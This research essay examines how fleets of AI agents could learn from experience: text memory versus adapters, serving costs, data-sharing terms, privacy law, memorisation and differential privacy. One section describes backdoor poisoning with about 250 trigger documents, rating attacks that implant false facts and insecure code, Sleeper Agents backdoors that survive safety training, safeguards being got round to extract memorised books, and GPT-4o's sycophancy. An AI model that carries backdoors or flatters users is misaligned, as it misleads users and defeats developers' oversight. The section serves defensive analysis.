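In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) report what they learned from building a memory system for IBM's products. Their agents practised on AppWorld, a simulated set of email, shopping and payment apps, and wrote one to three lessons after each task. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons. The system merged two lessons only if following one amounted to following the other, which left 191 guidelines, 144 of them based on a single lesson. The researchers then tested the agents on 168 new tasks, varying how many guidelines the agents were given.

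| Model | Guidelines in the input | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8% |
| | 12 | 82.7% |
| | 47 | 85.7% |
| | All 191 | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9% |
| | About 29, chosen for each task | 55.4% |
| | All 199 | 51.2% |

The 12 guidelines came from an early version in which Jayaram and colleagues asked for a small set of highly relevant rules. The guidelines read well but left out the one-off lessons, which contained most of the value. Text can preserve such lessons better than merged adapters, which dilute isolated facts. The weaker model seems to have done better with a selection, although its two results differ by only seven tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise.

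A lesson drawn from many sessions can still be wrong. Some of the apps return long lists one page at a time, and several attempts had led to the rule that the agent should keep requesting pages until one contains fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without memory. Jayaram and colleagues fixed the rule by hand. They wouldn't leave such a system running unattended unless it could also detect rules that are false or out of date. Without such a check, the building firm's rule about duplicates would stay in force after the supplier changed its software.

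Elaborate memory systems don't always beat the plain record. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, which changed its structure halfway through. They measured learning as

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without),

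so an agent that improves from 40 to 55 out of 100 has a gain of 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input. The same model with a notepad that it edited itself gained 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, the full history gained 20.1%, and a system that extracted and retrieved memories did equally well. A third system, which kept a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost of the full history.

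Asawa and colleagues also saw agents stick to early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them. Even the best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement, so current models are still poor at using experience recorded as text. But the sequences contained only tens of problems, which favours keeping everything in the input. After several years, the building firm's history would no longer fit there.

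A store can also get worse as it fills up. In *Experience Scaling* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), several copies of Llama-3 answered exam questions and shared what they learned. Their accuracy rose and then levelled off. When the researchers deliberately overfilled the store, combining similar entries improved the answers in most subjects, but combining too many made them worse.

### The saxophone and the filing cabinet

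An essay called *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that text may be all that most jobs need. After each task, the model would write short memories, which stay in its input, and detailed documentation, which it opens when necessary. Suppose the model can read a million tokens at once and keeps half of that free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half lasts

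500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

At 1,000 tokens of new memories a day, the space for notes would last 500 days. By then, the developer may have released a new version, which inherits the notes and compresses them. The essay's numbers are made up, but they show the limit is fairly generous, particularly since most details can go into the documentation.

According to the essay, current notes are poor because they are hard to write well. The model has to guess what a fresh copy won't know and how it will interpret a short reminder. The essay proposes training this skill directly. One copy would finish a task and write notes, other copies would use them on similar and unrelated tasks, and the reward would depend on all the copies' results, minus a penalty for length. The author hadn't tested this. If it worked, the developer could put the general skill of note-taking in the shared weights,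 while each customer's notes stayed with that customer.

Patel argues the opposite with his saxophone analogy, in which each beginner has only the previous students' written notes to go on. He argues that no such notes, however many students contributed, would let a beginner play well on her first attempt, because at some point the experience has to get into the brain. He expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

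The analogy is convincing for skills the model lacks, but a model that arrives at the building firm already knows how to keep books. It is like a professional saxophonist joining a new band. She only needs a note that the band plays a song in a different key or skips the second chorus. Much of what the accountant learned in six months was this sort of detail.

The AppWorld results mostly fit this distinction. Jayaram and colleagues found that guidelines helped most with tasks the models had nearly been able to do. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did improve on the hard tasks, completing 31.8% with memory and 19.1% without. But it completed every task in a group of related hard tasks only 9.5% of the time, up from 4.8%. A note may help a model solve one version of a problem without giving it the skill to solve the others.

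Some skills are hard to describe but can be shown through examples. The accountant may not be able to describe the kind of report the finance director reads, but she can collect three that he answered and three that he ignored. A model can learn a good deal from these if it already writes well enough to imitate them. Notes work well for facts, rules and examples that redirect a skill the model already has. A new skill that takes a lot of practice requires changing the weights, either the shared ones or the customer's own.

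### What separate weights can add

For each customer, a developer could train a full copy of the weights, or keep the shared model and train only an adapter. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared an adapter with plain history, using a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of file apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. The agent worked through one setting's tasks in sequence. It made 16 scored attempts at each new task before learning from them.

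| What carries over to the next task | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| An adapter trained by RL | 37.0% |
| Earlier successful attempts, kept in the input | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from text. The adapter added 2.2 points to the best result with text alone, which is small compared with the margins of error, though it raised the average with all four methods of choosing which attempts to keep. The training method also mattered. When Mirtaheri and colleagues trained the adapter by self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers after seeing extra feedback, average success without history fell to 27.1%.

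The adapter corrected a bad habit that the agent had picked up from the text. With earlier attempts in its input, the agent spent less time exploring, but it also skipped checks that the new task required. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. After RL, it queried the database again. A bookkeeping copy might likewise follow its notes on deposits without checking the ledger.

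The experiment also shows why adapters are hard to train on the job. Training even a small adapter takes scored examples. The agent in the experiment could attempt each task 16 times, and an automatic grader scored every attempt, but the building firm's copy books a real deposit once and may not hear about a mistake for months.

Other comparisons suggest that text and weights suit different kinds of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on a model with 8 billion weights. When facts in Wikipedia changed, rewriting the model's instructions taught it the new facts better than any other method, but accuracy on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the weights by self-distillation did worse, and accuracy on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Self-distillation did better than rewriting the instructions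 when the model had to predict share prices from company reports, each of which contains only a faint signal. It reached about 62% accuracy on later years, while rewriting the instructions made predictions for those years worse.

When all lessons share one text, an edit for a new fact can spoil an old one. Storing each lesson as a separate entry can prevent some of this damage, because one entry can be replaced without changing the others. A fact that changes on a known date is easy to correct in text, but a weak pattern across thousands of cases is hard to write down. Updating text and weights together may help when a job involves both. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), a model that did this while learning three tasks one after another averaged between 49.0% and 51.4%, better than every version that relied on RL, including one whose instructions changed only when a new task began.

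### What private weights cost to run

To produce a token, a processor has to fetch the weights from memory and then calculate with them. Fetching takes the same time whether the processor is writing one answer or a thousand, so providers serve many requests together, which is called batching. If fetching the weights takes time *R*, calculating one token takes time *C*, and the batch contains *B* requests, the time per token is roughly the larger of

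*R* / *B* and *C*.

A larger batch therefore saves time until *B* reaches *R*/*C*. Patel roughly estimates that this point is above 2,400 requests for a model like DeepSeek V3. A thousand building firms with one busy copy each would fill less than half of such a batch, even if they all used the same weights.

If every firm had its own full set of weights, each firm's requests would run in batches of one. Patel thinks this might make the computation more than 100 times less efficient. The formula gives a factor of 2,400, but DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, so a lone request has to fetch only about an eighteenth of them. That reduces the factor to about 130, in line with Patel's figure. The provider also has to keep the entire private copy in memory, even when the firm is closed. Patel concludes that private weights favour big organisations,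 whose staff and agents can generate thousands of requests at once.

Adapters avoid most of this penalty, because the processor can fetch the shared weights once for the whole batch and then add each customer's small correction. Take a table of 17 million weights, with a LoRA adapter of 65,536 numbers for each customer. For one request from each of a thousand customers, the processor has to fetch

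- 17 million numbers if all of them use only the shared weights,
- 82 million if each also has an adapter, and
- 17 billion if each has a full copy.

With adapters, the processor fetches almost five times as much data as with the shared weights alone, but only about a two-hundredth as much as with full copies. The developer probably also has to retrain the adapters whenever it changes the shared model.

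Notes need no training, but the model has to read them at every step of a task. In Jayaram and colleagues' tests, including all 191 guidelines increased tokens per task by 78%, while including a set of 47 increased them by 27%. Providers can reduce the extra computation by caching notes that stay the same. For a handful of local rules, notes clearly take fewer resources than an adapter. An adapter becomes attractive when the copy would otherwise have to read thousands of examples for every task.

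### Dividing up one bookkeeper's lessons

Suppose the building firm books 200 invoices a week, and its bookkeeper checks each entry. The copy's lessons might go to the following places:

| Lesson | Where it goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How to read invoices and spot ones that don't add up | Shared weights | Every firm needs it, and errors take too many forms to list |
| Firms treat deposits differently, so look for the rule | Shared weights | The rule is local, but looking for it is useful everywhere |
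| This firm books deposits as revenue | A note in every session | It fits in one sentence, and the copy needs it often |
| One supplier sends every invoice twice | A dated note that the copy finds by searching | It matters only for this supplier and may stop being true |
| When each client's accounts are due | The firm's calendar | A second copy of the dates would soon be wrong |
| Which reports the finance director reads | A note with several examples | His taste is easier to show than to describe |
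| Which of 300 cost codes an invoice belongs to | Possibly an adapter | The choice follows patterns that nobody has written down, and it comes up 200 times a week |

An adapter looks worthwhile only for the last lesson. If training takes 1,000 checked entries, the firm will have enough after five weeks. It should first try something cheaper, such as showing the copy the ten most similar past invoices, and pay for an adapter only if the copy still makes too many mistakes. A firm with ten invoices a week would need almost two years to collect enough examples, so it should stay with the cheaper method.

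The division can change over time. If hundreds of firms have notes about suppliers that send duplicates, the developer could train the shared model to check for duplicates at every firm. The names of particular suppliers would stay in each firm's own notes.

Some lessons are hard to store in either notes or an adapter. After a few years, the accountant may know how far to trust each site manager's cost estimates, depending on the type of building and how worried he sounds. She learned this from perhaps four estimates a year, far too few to train an adapter. A note could record that one manager usually underestimates the cost of timber, but it would miss most of what she knows.

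## Can the experience be pooled without exposing or corrupting it?

If the developer trains the shared model to check for duplicate invoices, the examples come from customers' records. The building firm's ledger contains its own customers' names, its suppliers' bank details and the prices it pays for timber, and the copies that serve its competitors use the same weights. The firm has to agree before the developer can pool its records. The model then has to apply what it learned about duplicates without repeating those details, and the developer has to be able to trust that the records haven't been falsified.

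### Whose sessions may a developer use?

Most providers train on individuals' sessions unless the individual objects, and on businesses' sessions only if the business agrees. Anthropic adopted this arrangement in 2025 for its personal plans, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic had previously trained only on the sessions of users who switched training on. Personal ChatGPT accounts also share data by default, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced the same default for Copilot's individual plans in April 2026, but not for Copilot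 Business or Enterprise.

| Service | Does the provider train on sessions? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user turns training off | Up to 5 years with training on, otherwise 30 days |
| Claude for Work | Not by default | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude API | Not by default, but organisations can share Claude Code sessions | Usually 30 days, or up to 2 years if shared |
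| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | Not by default | Depends on the plan and its settings |
| OpenAI API | Not by default, but some organisations can share sessions | About 30 days |
| Gemini app, personal account | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off |
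| Gemini in Google Workspace | Not without the customer's permission | Administrators decide |
| Gemini API | Yes on the free tier, no on the paid tier | For a limited period on the paid tier, to detect abuse |
| Cursor Free and Pro | Yes, if the user leaves Privacy Mode off | Cursor may store code, prompts and editor actions |
| Cursor Business and Enterprise | Not by default | Outside model providers keep nothing, but Cursor may store some code |

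Anthropic's retention periods come from its *How long do you store my data?* and, for business customers, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. OpenAI's are less certain because they come from a third party's summary, BAA Atlas' *Does ChatGPT train on your data?*. Google keeps chats for up to three years once human reviewers have seen them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get the same protection for free use as for paid use. Cursor's terms appear in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026). Its business accounts have Privacy Mode on by default, according to *Cursor*, guidance from the British government department Defra.

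A pool built under these terms is skewed toward personal accounts, so it contains many sessions where people ask about a tax rule but few where firms close their books. The building firm's sessions would be missing if it had a business account, though a self-employed bookkeeper doing the same work on a personal plan might contribute hers. The skew is smaller in programming, because many programmers do professional work on individual plans. This may be one more reason fleet learning has advanced furthest in coding assistants.

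Some business sessions enter the pool through feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that Anthropic may train on a session when a business user rates an answer or reports a bug. Google says it does not use such feedback to train the models behind Workspace. Rated sessions are probably an unusual sample, since people rarely rate routine work such as an invoice.

Google's promise to Workspace customers covers training "outside your domain", so it doesn't rule out a model that serves only the customer who supplied the records. Terms like this therefore hinder pooling across customers more than they hinder adapters or private weights for a single firm.

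Other suppliers have wider permission to train on customer data. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) reports that standard clauses in business software contracts give AI vendors broad rights to train on source code, financial records and legal documents. A company that sells accounting software to a thousand firms may therefore be better able to pool bookkeeping experience than the developer of the language model.

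Short retention periods can also keep the developer from learning from late feedback. If it deletes sessions after 30 days, it can't link a booking to an auditor's objection ten months later, but it can if it keeps them for 18 months.

### What developers offer for the data

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel forecast that if real use became the main way to improve models, developers would pay for access to it. They might subsidise customers who allowed training on their sessions, particularly those involving difficult and valuable work. They might also withhold their best models from firms that wouldn't share.

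The subsidies already exist on a small scale. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes free tokens for eligible organisations that share their API traffic, up to 1 million a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. A million tokens may not cover even one long agent session, and the offer excludes tool use. It mostly rewards short exchanges, although there is most to learn from long agent sessions.

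Anthropic's programme is aimed at agent work, and organisations that join can share their Claude Code sessions for training (*About the Development Partner Program*). In 2025, Anthropic gave members a 30% discount on input tokens for its Sonnet models, which took $0.90 off the price per million. The discount ran until the end of July, and the current programme page doesn't mention one. People outside the company can't tell whether enough organisations now share without payment or the data wasn't worth the discount.

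There is less evidence for the second half of Patel's forecast. Anthropic requires organisations that normally have no data stored to turn storage on before they can use certain models. In November 2026, it relaxed this policy for its Mythos and Fable models by letting business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). Access to some models therefore does depend on data terms, but those terms concern storage, and Anthropic still doesn't train on business sessions by default.

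A firm's agreement to share its traffic may not be enough. OpenAI asks organisations that share traffic to confirm that they have the necessary permissions, and to leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary. Removing confidential material from a bookkeeping log would leave very little to share.

### What data-protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, such as the customers named on the building firm's invoices. It doesn't cover the price of timber, which the firm has to protect by contract. Under the regulation, a company may collect personal data only for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. If a customer gave her address so that the firm could build an extension, using it to train a language model may be incompatible with that purpose.

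The company also needs a legal basis for processing the data, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest requires that the processing be necessary for a lawful aim and that the person's own interests don't outweigh that aim. People can object to processing on this basis. Google relies on legitimate interest when it uses European chats to improve its models, and on consent when it uses audio and recordings of live conversations.

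A business customer is usually the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, and the AI provider is only a processor acting on the customer's instructions. The provider can't use the records for its own purposes without a new agreement and a legal basis. Business sessions are therefore excluded by default for legal as well as commercial reasons, and a discount alone might not be enough to include them.

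The right to erasure is hardest to reconcile with pooling. A developer can delete a stored session but can't find its effect on billions of weights and subtract it. Anthropic states that if a user turns training off or deletes a chat, the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* says deletion rights are limited and requests about the training data are complex.

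The European Data Protection Board (2024), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that whether a trained model still contains personal data depends on the case. A developer can call its model anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it, directly or by asking it questions. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator could order it to delete the model.

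Frequent updates make it harder to remove a firm's records from a model. Suppose the model was trained on the records in week 10 and the firm withdraws in week 50. To remove their influence completely, the developer would have to go back to the week 9 checkpoint and repeat every update since, without those records. A developer that starts each release from the same original checkpoint, as Corrêa and colleagues did in their planning experiment, can leave the records out of the next release, though this approach requires much more training.

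### How much do models memorise?

A model has memorised a passage when it can reproduce the text, rather than only a general pattern learned from it. Researchers commonly test this by giving the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the exact next 50 tokens. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that a model with 6 billion weights could reproduce at least 1% of its training text in this way. Larger models memorised more, and passages were easier to extract when they occurred many times in the training data or when the researchers supplied a longer beginning.

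*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four commercial models would continue books from a short opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of one book after the researchers got around its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. Safeguards evidently affected what the models produced, but they did not remove the text from the weights.

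A model's memorization of a famous novel is weak evidence that it would memorize one firm's ledger, because copies and quotations of the novel appear all over the web. Most session records appear only once, but parts of them repeat. If a supplier's bank details are on 20 invoices a week, they enter the pool more than 1,000 times a year, even if the developer has removed every duplicate session. The developer would also have to look for repetition within the records.

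No model could memorise everything a large fleet records. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that held for a model with a trillion weights, far larger than those tested, it could store 3.6 trillion bits. The low estimate of Google's usable experience was 2.1 trillion tokens a day, which is 6.3 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. A single day's logs would exceed the model's capacity, so it would have to generalise. It would still memorise a small part of the logs, which could include a firm's bank details.

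Developers try to remove personal information before training. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. Software can find an account number or an email address by its format. It has more trouble catching a sentence such as "we'll go down to 4% on the hospital job", which contains no name or number that looks private but could lose the firm a contract if exposed.

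### What federated learning keeps local

Federated learning keeps the records on the customer's device or server, so a thief can't get them by copying a central store of logs. But the weight changes sent out are computed from those records and can reveal their contents.

A simple example is the table of weights that a language model uses to read its input, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In many models, a training step changes only the rows for tokens that occurred in the text, so anyone who sees which rows changed knows which words the customer used. Recovering their order takes more work. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes a method that starts with random input, computes its gradient, and adjusts the input until the gradient matches the one a participant sent. The resulting input closely resembled the participant's private image or text.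 *DAGER* (2024) describes a method for language models that recovered whole batches of up to 128 texts exactly.

The usual countermeasure is secure aggregation, which lets the centre see the sum of the changes but none of the individual ones. Take three copies with gradients of −1, −2 and −24. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 50 for the first and second copies, −30 for the first and third, and 80 for the second and third, the copies send

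- −1 + 50 − 30 = 19,
- −2 − 50 + 80 = 28,
- −24 + 30 − 80 = −74.

None of these reveals the gradient behind it, but they add up to −27, the same total as the original gradients. The centre can divide that total by three and update the model as usual.

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what during training by showing the developer only the sum of the contributions. The model can still memorise a passage from the contributed data. Tampering is also harder to find, because the developer can't inspect individual contributions.

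### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one contributor can affect the result. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two sets of training data that are identical except that one of them also includes a particular firm's records. A training method *M*, which involves some randomness, is differentially private if for every set of possible outcomes *S*

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*) + *δ*,

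and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. The number *ε* (epsilon) measures how much the firm's participation can change the probability of any outcome. At *ε* = 0, it changes nothing. At *ε* = 1, it can multiply a probability by at most 2.7, and at *ε* = 2 by at most 7.4. The much smaller *δ* allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails.

To achieve this in training, the developer shrinks any contribution that exceeds a fixed size *C*, adds up the contributions, and adds random noise to the total. More noise gives a smaller *ε* but a less accurate update. Each further update on the same firm's records weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting, the values of *ε* add up, so weekly updates at *ε* = 0.1 come to 5.2 over a year, which allows a factor of about 180. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows as the fleet keeps learning from the same customers.

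The best-known recent test is VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an *ε* of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data, they detected no memorisation. Google judged the model to be about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier.

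The loss was much larger on factual knowledge than on social reasoning. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8%. On SocialIQA, which asks how people would react in everyday situations, the scores were 46.2% and 48.9%, though guessing would score about 33%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of privacy protection, because Gemma 3 also learned from a larger model. Still, privacy protection would probably reduce recall of isolated facts most, because each one appears in relatively few training passages.

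VaultGemma's guarantee would also be too weak for the building firm. It covers a single sequence, and a firm that contributes 100 sequences has a combined *ε* of up to 200, which offers no meaningful protection. A fleet would need a guarantee that covers everything a customer contributes. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes keyboard models that Google trained with a guarantee for each user, but those models are far smaller than VaultGemma, and each round of training drew on thousands of phones.

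### Privacy against rare lessons

If a method lets no single contributor change the model much, the model can't learn much that only one contributor knows. Suppose that without the building firm's records, the model would have a 1% chance of recognising that a certain supplier sends every invoice twice. If the guarantee for each firm is *ε* = 1, adding the records can raise that chance to at most 2.7% (leaving *δ* aside), no matter how many examples the firm has or how clear they are. If five firms know about the supplier, their combined records can raise the chance by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148, so the guarantee no longer prevents the model from learning it.

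If the noise added for privacy is typically ten times the largest contribution a firm may make, a lesson from one firm moves the total by at most a tenth of the noise and is practically invisible. A lesson from 1,000 firms can move it by up to 100 times the noise. In a larger fleet, the noise therefore obscures common lessons less, but it obscures a lesson that still comes from one firm just as much.

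This loss is mostly minor, because most of what only one firm knows belongs in that firm's notes anyway. It is serious for lessons that come from one customer but would help everyone, such as how to spot a new kind of invoice fraud that has so far hit a single firm. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect this kind of loss. When a large share of all cases belongs to rare types, a learner has to memorise single examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. A developer could still have a person write a general warning about the fraud, without names or amounts, and train on that with the firm's permission. This is practical for a few important cases, but hardly for thousands of small ones.

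### How few bad examples it takes

Pooling also gives every contributor some influence over everyone else's model. Patel asks how a developer that merges what its copies learn could stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt a model stayed roughly constant as the model and its training data grew. Until recently, it seemed that an attacker would have to corrupt a fixed percentage of the data, which would have given a large pool some protection. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding poisoned documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at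 every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The behaviour was simple and harmless, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a large commercial model something complicated or get past its safety training. Further training on clean text also weakened the backdoor. But if the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, the extra data from a growing fleet doesn't make an attack less effective. Growth may even make attacks easier, since more people can contribute.

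The finding is also encouraging, because it suggests that rare lessons may need fewer than the 1,000 examples assumed earlier. A supplier's name followed by an unusual rule is much like a trigger phrase followed by an unusual response. If 250 dishonest examples can still affect what a model learns from a huge pool, 250 honest ones might too. At one invoice a week, the building firm would collect 250 in just under five years.

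Attackers can corrupt a model without writing training documents if the developer trains it on user ratings. Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user who could only send prompts and rate the answers could make lasting changes to a model later trained on those ratings. Their attacks inserted false facts, including invented financial news, and made the model more likely to write insecure code for other users.

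Feedback can corrupt a model even when users give it honestly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. People like agreeable answers, so millions of sincere ratings pushed the model toward flattery.

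### Defences

Filtering out records that look wrong works against crude attacks and broken sessions, but a false record can look normal. A log entry that a firm books deposits as revenue may be accurate, or somebody may have planted it because they want other firms to make that mistake. The developer could accept only lessons that several unrelated customers confirm, but this would again exclude anything that only one customer knows.

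A limit per contributor makes an attack harder. If an attack takes 250 examples and the developer accepts at most five from each account, the attacker needs 50 accounts. Differential privacy has a similar effect because it limits every contributor's influence, honest or not. Both defenses depend on the accounts belonging to different people. Anyone can open 50 free accounts, but faking 50 firms with contracts and payment histories is hard. Unfortunately, providers exclude firms' sessions by default and train on sessions from free accounts.

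Testing before release catches damage to ordinary behaviour, but a backdoor stays hidden unless a test contains the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one session in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen test sessions have a 1% chance of including it. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, built backdoors into models and found that standard safety training failed to remove them. Training a model on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

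Developers can also overrule a warning from testing. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it. OpenAI limited the damage by restoring the previous version, which it had kept. If a fleet updates every few hours, its developer needs to keep old checkpoints and a record of which sessions went into each one, so that it can remove a bad batch without losing every good lesson that came after it.

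## How long does it take for a lesson to reach every copy?

A lesson from one firm has to pass through five steps before the fleet can use it:

delay = waiting for the outcome + collecting enough cases + training + testing + release.

A developer can work on several lessons at once, testing one checkpoint while copies gather data for the next, but each lesson still has to go through all five steps.

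| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the outcome | Seconds for an autocomplete suggestion, up to an hour for a code edit | Ten months for an auditor's objection |
| Collecting enough cases | A few hours for reactions that most users give | 10 days for a rare invoicing error met by a million copies, centuries for one firm's habit |
| Training | Hours for one update | Probably weeks or months for a new model version |
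| Testing | Part of a five-hour cycle | Probably weeks or months for a new model version, ten months for a robotaxi fleet |
| Release | Less than two hours | Days for a staged release, over a year for customers who keep an old version |

Most of the fast cases come from Cursor's Tab and Composer, as Jain and Jackson and colleagues described them.

### From training data to release

Developers of large models rarely publish how long each step takes, but they do publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. The gap between the cutoff and the release date covers training, testing and release combined. The dates in the next table come from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. Where the developer gives only a month, the table shows the gap as a range.

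| Model | Training data ends | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 8–12 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 9–13 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 18 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 18–23 weeks |

These gaps are only a rough guide to how fast a fleet could learn. The cutoff date refers to the model's knowledge of the world, and a developer might add recent session logs late in training without changing that date.

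But a lesson that just misses a cutoff has to wait for the next one. An event on 1 February 2026 came too late for Fable 5, and the first Anthropic model in the table that could have learned of it was Opus 5, almost six months later. A new version doesn't always have newer data, either. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists data up to January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Anthropic gives the later Fable 5.2 the same June cutoff as Fable 5.1.

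Even after a new version is released, the lesson reaches some copies later than others. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Business customers may also keep an old version because they have tested their own software with it. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5 before June 2027, so a customer who keeps it until then will go more than 16 months without the lesson from February.

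### Four speeds of learning

Retraining is the slowest way for a copy to benefit from experience, but it reaches the most copies. The delays in this table start once the outcome is known and there are enough cases.

| Method | Delay | Examples needed | Who can use the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Seconds | Often one | One copy, until its session ends |
| Written memory | The next session | Often one | Every copy that reads the same notes |
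| Live retraining | 2 to 5 hours at Cursor | Many | Every copy of the current model |
| New model version | About 2 to 5 months | Many | Every copy whose customer adopts the new version |

A developer can use a faster method until a slower one is ready. If a tax rate changes overnight, the developer can put a note in every copy's input the same day and train the change into the weights later. A skill that takes practice, however, can reach the copies only through retraining.

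### What a delay costs

How much a delay matters depends on how long the lesson stays useful. Suppose a government website for electronic invoices develops a fault that lasts 30 days, and some copies find a way around it. If the lesson is equally valuable on each of its *L* useful days and arrives after *d* days, the share of its value lost is

*d* / *L*, up to a maximum of 100%.

If a website is broken for 30 days, live retraining that takes five hours would lose 0.7% of the lesson's value. A new version that arrived after four months would lose all of it, because the website would have been working again for three months.

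| Delay | Lesson useful for 30 days | For one year | For five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours | 0.7% lost | 0.06% lost | 0.01% lost |
| One week | 23% lost | 2% lost | 0.4% lost |
| Four months | 100% lost | 33% lost | 7% lost |

Most accounting skills stay useful for years, so a developer that releases a new version every few months loses little by waiting. Fast retraining helps most with lessons that are both short-lived and common. A short-lived but rare lesson may expire while the fleet is still collecting cases. If collecting them takes 10 days, a lesson that stays useful for 30 days loses a third of its value before training begins.

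Faster training also does little for decisions with outcomes that take a long time to appear. Suppose the building firm lets a customer pay for an extension over 12 months and wants to know whether this was wise. With weekly updates, the lesson reaches the fleet after about 372 days. Five-hour updates would cut this by less than 2%.

By then, the session that led to the decision is also out of date as training material. At one new version every five hours, Composer would have gone through about 1,750 more versions. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older versions' sessions can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The developer could still use the outcome as a corrected example for the model to imitate.

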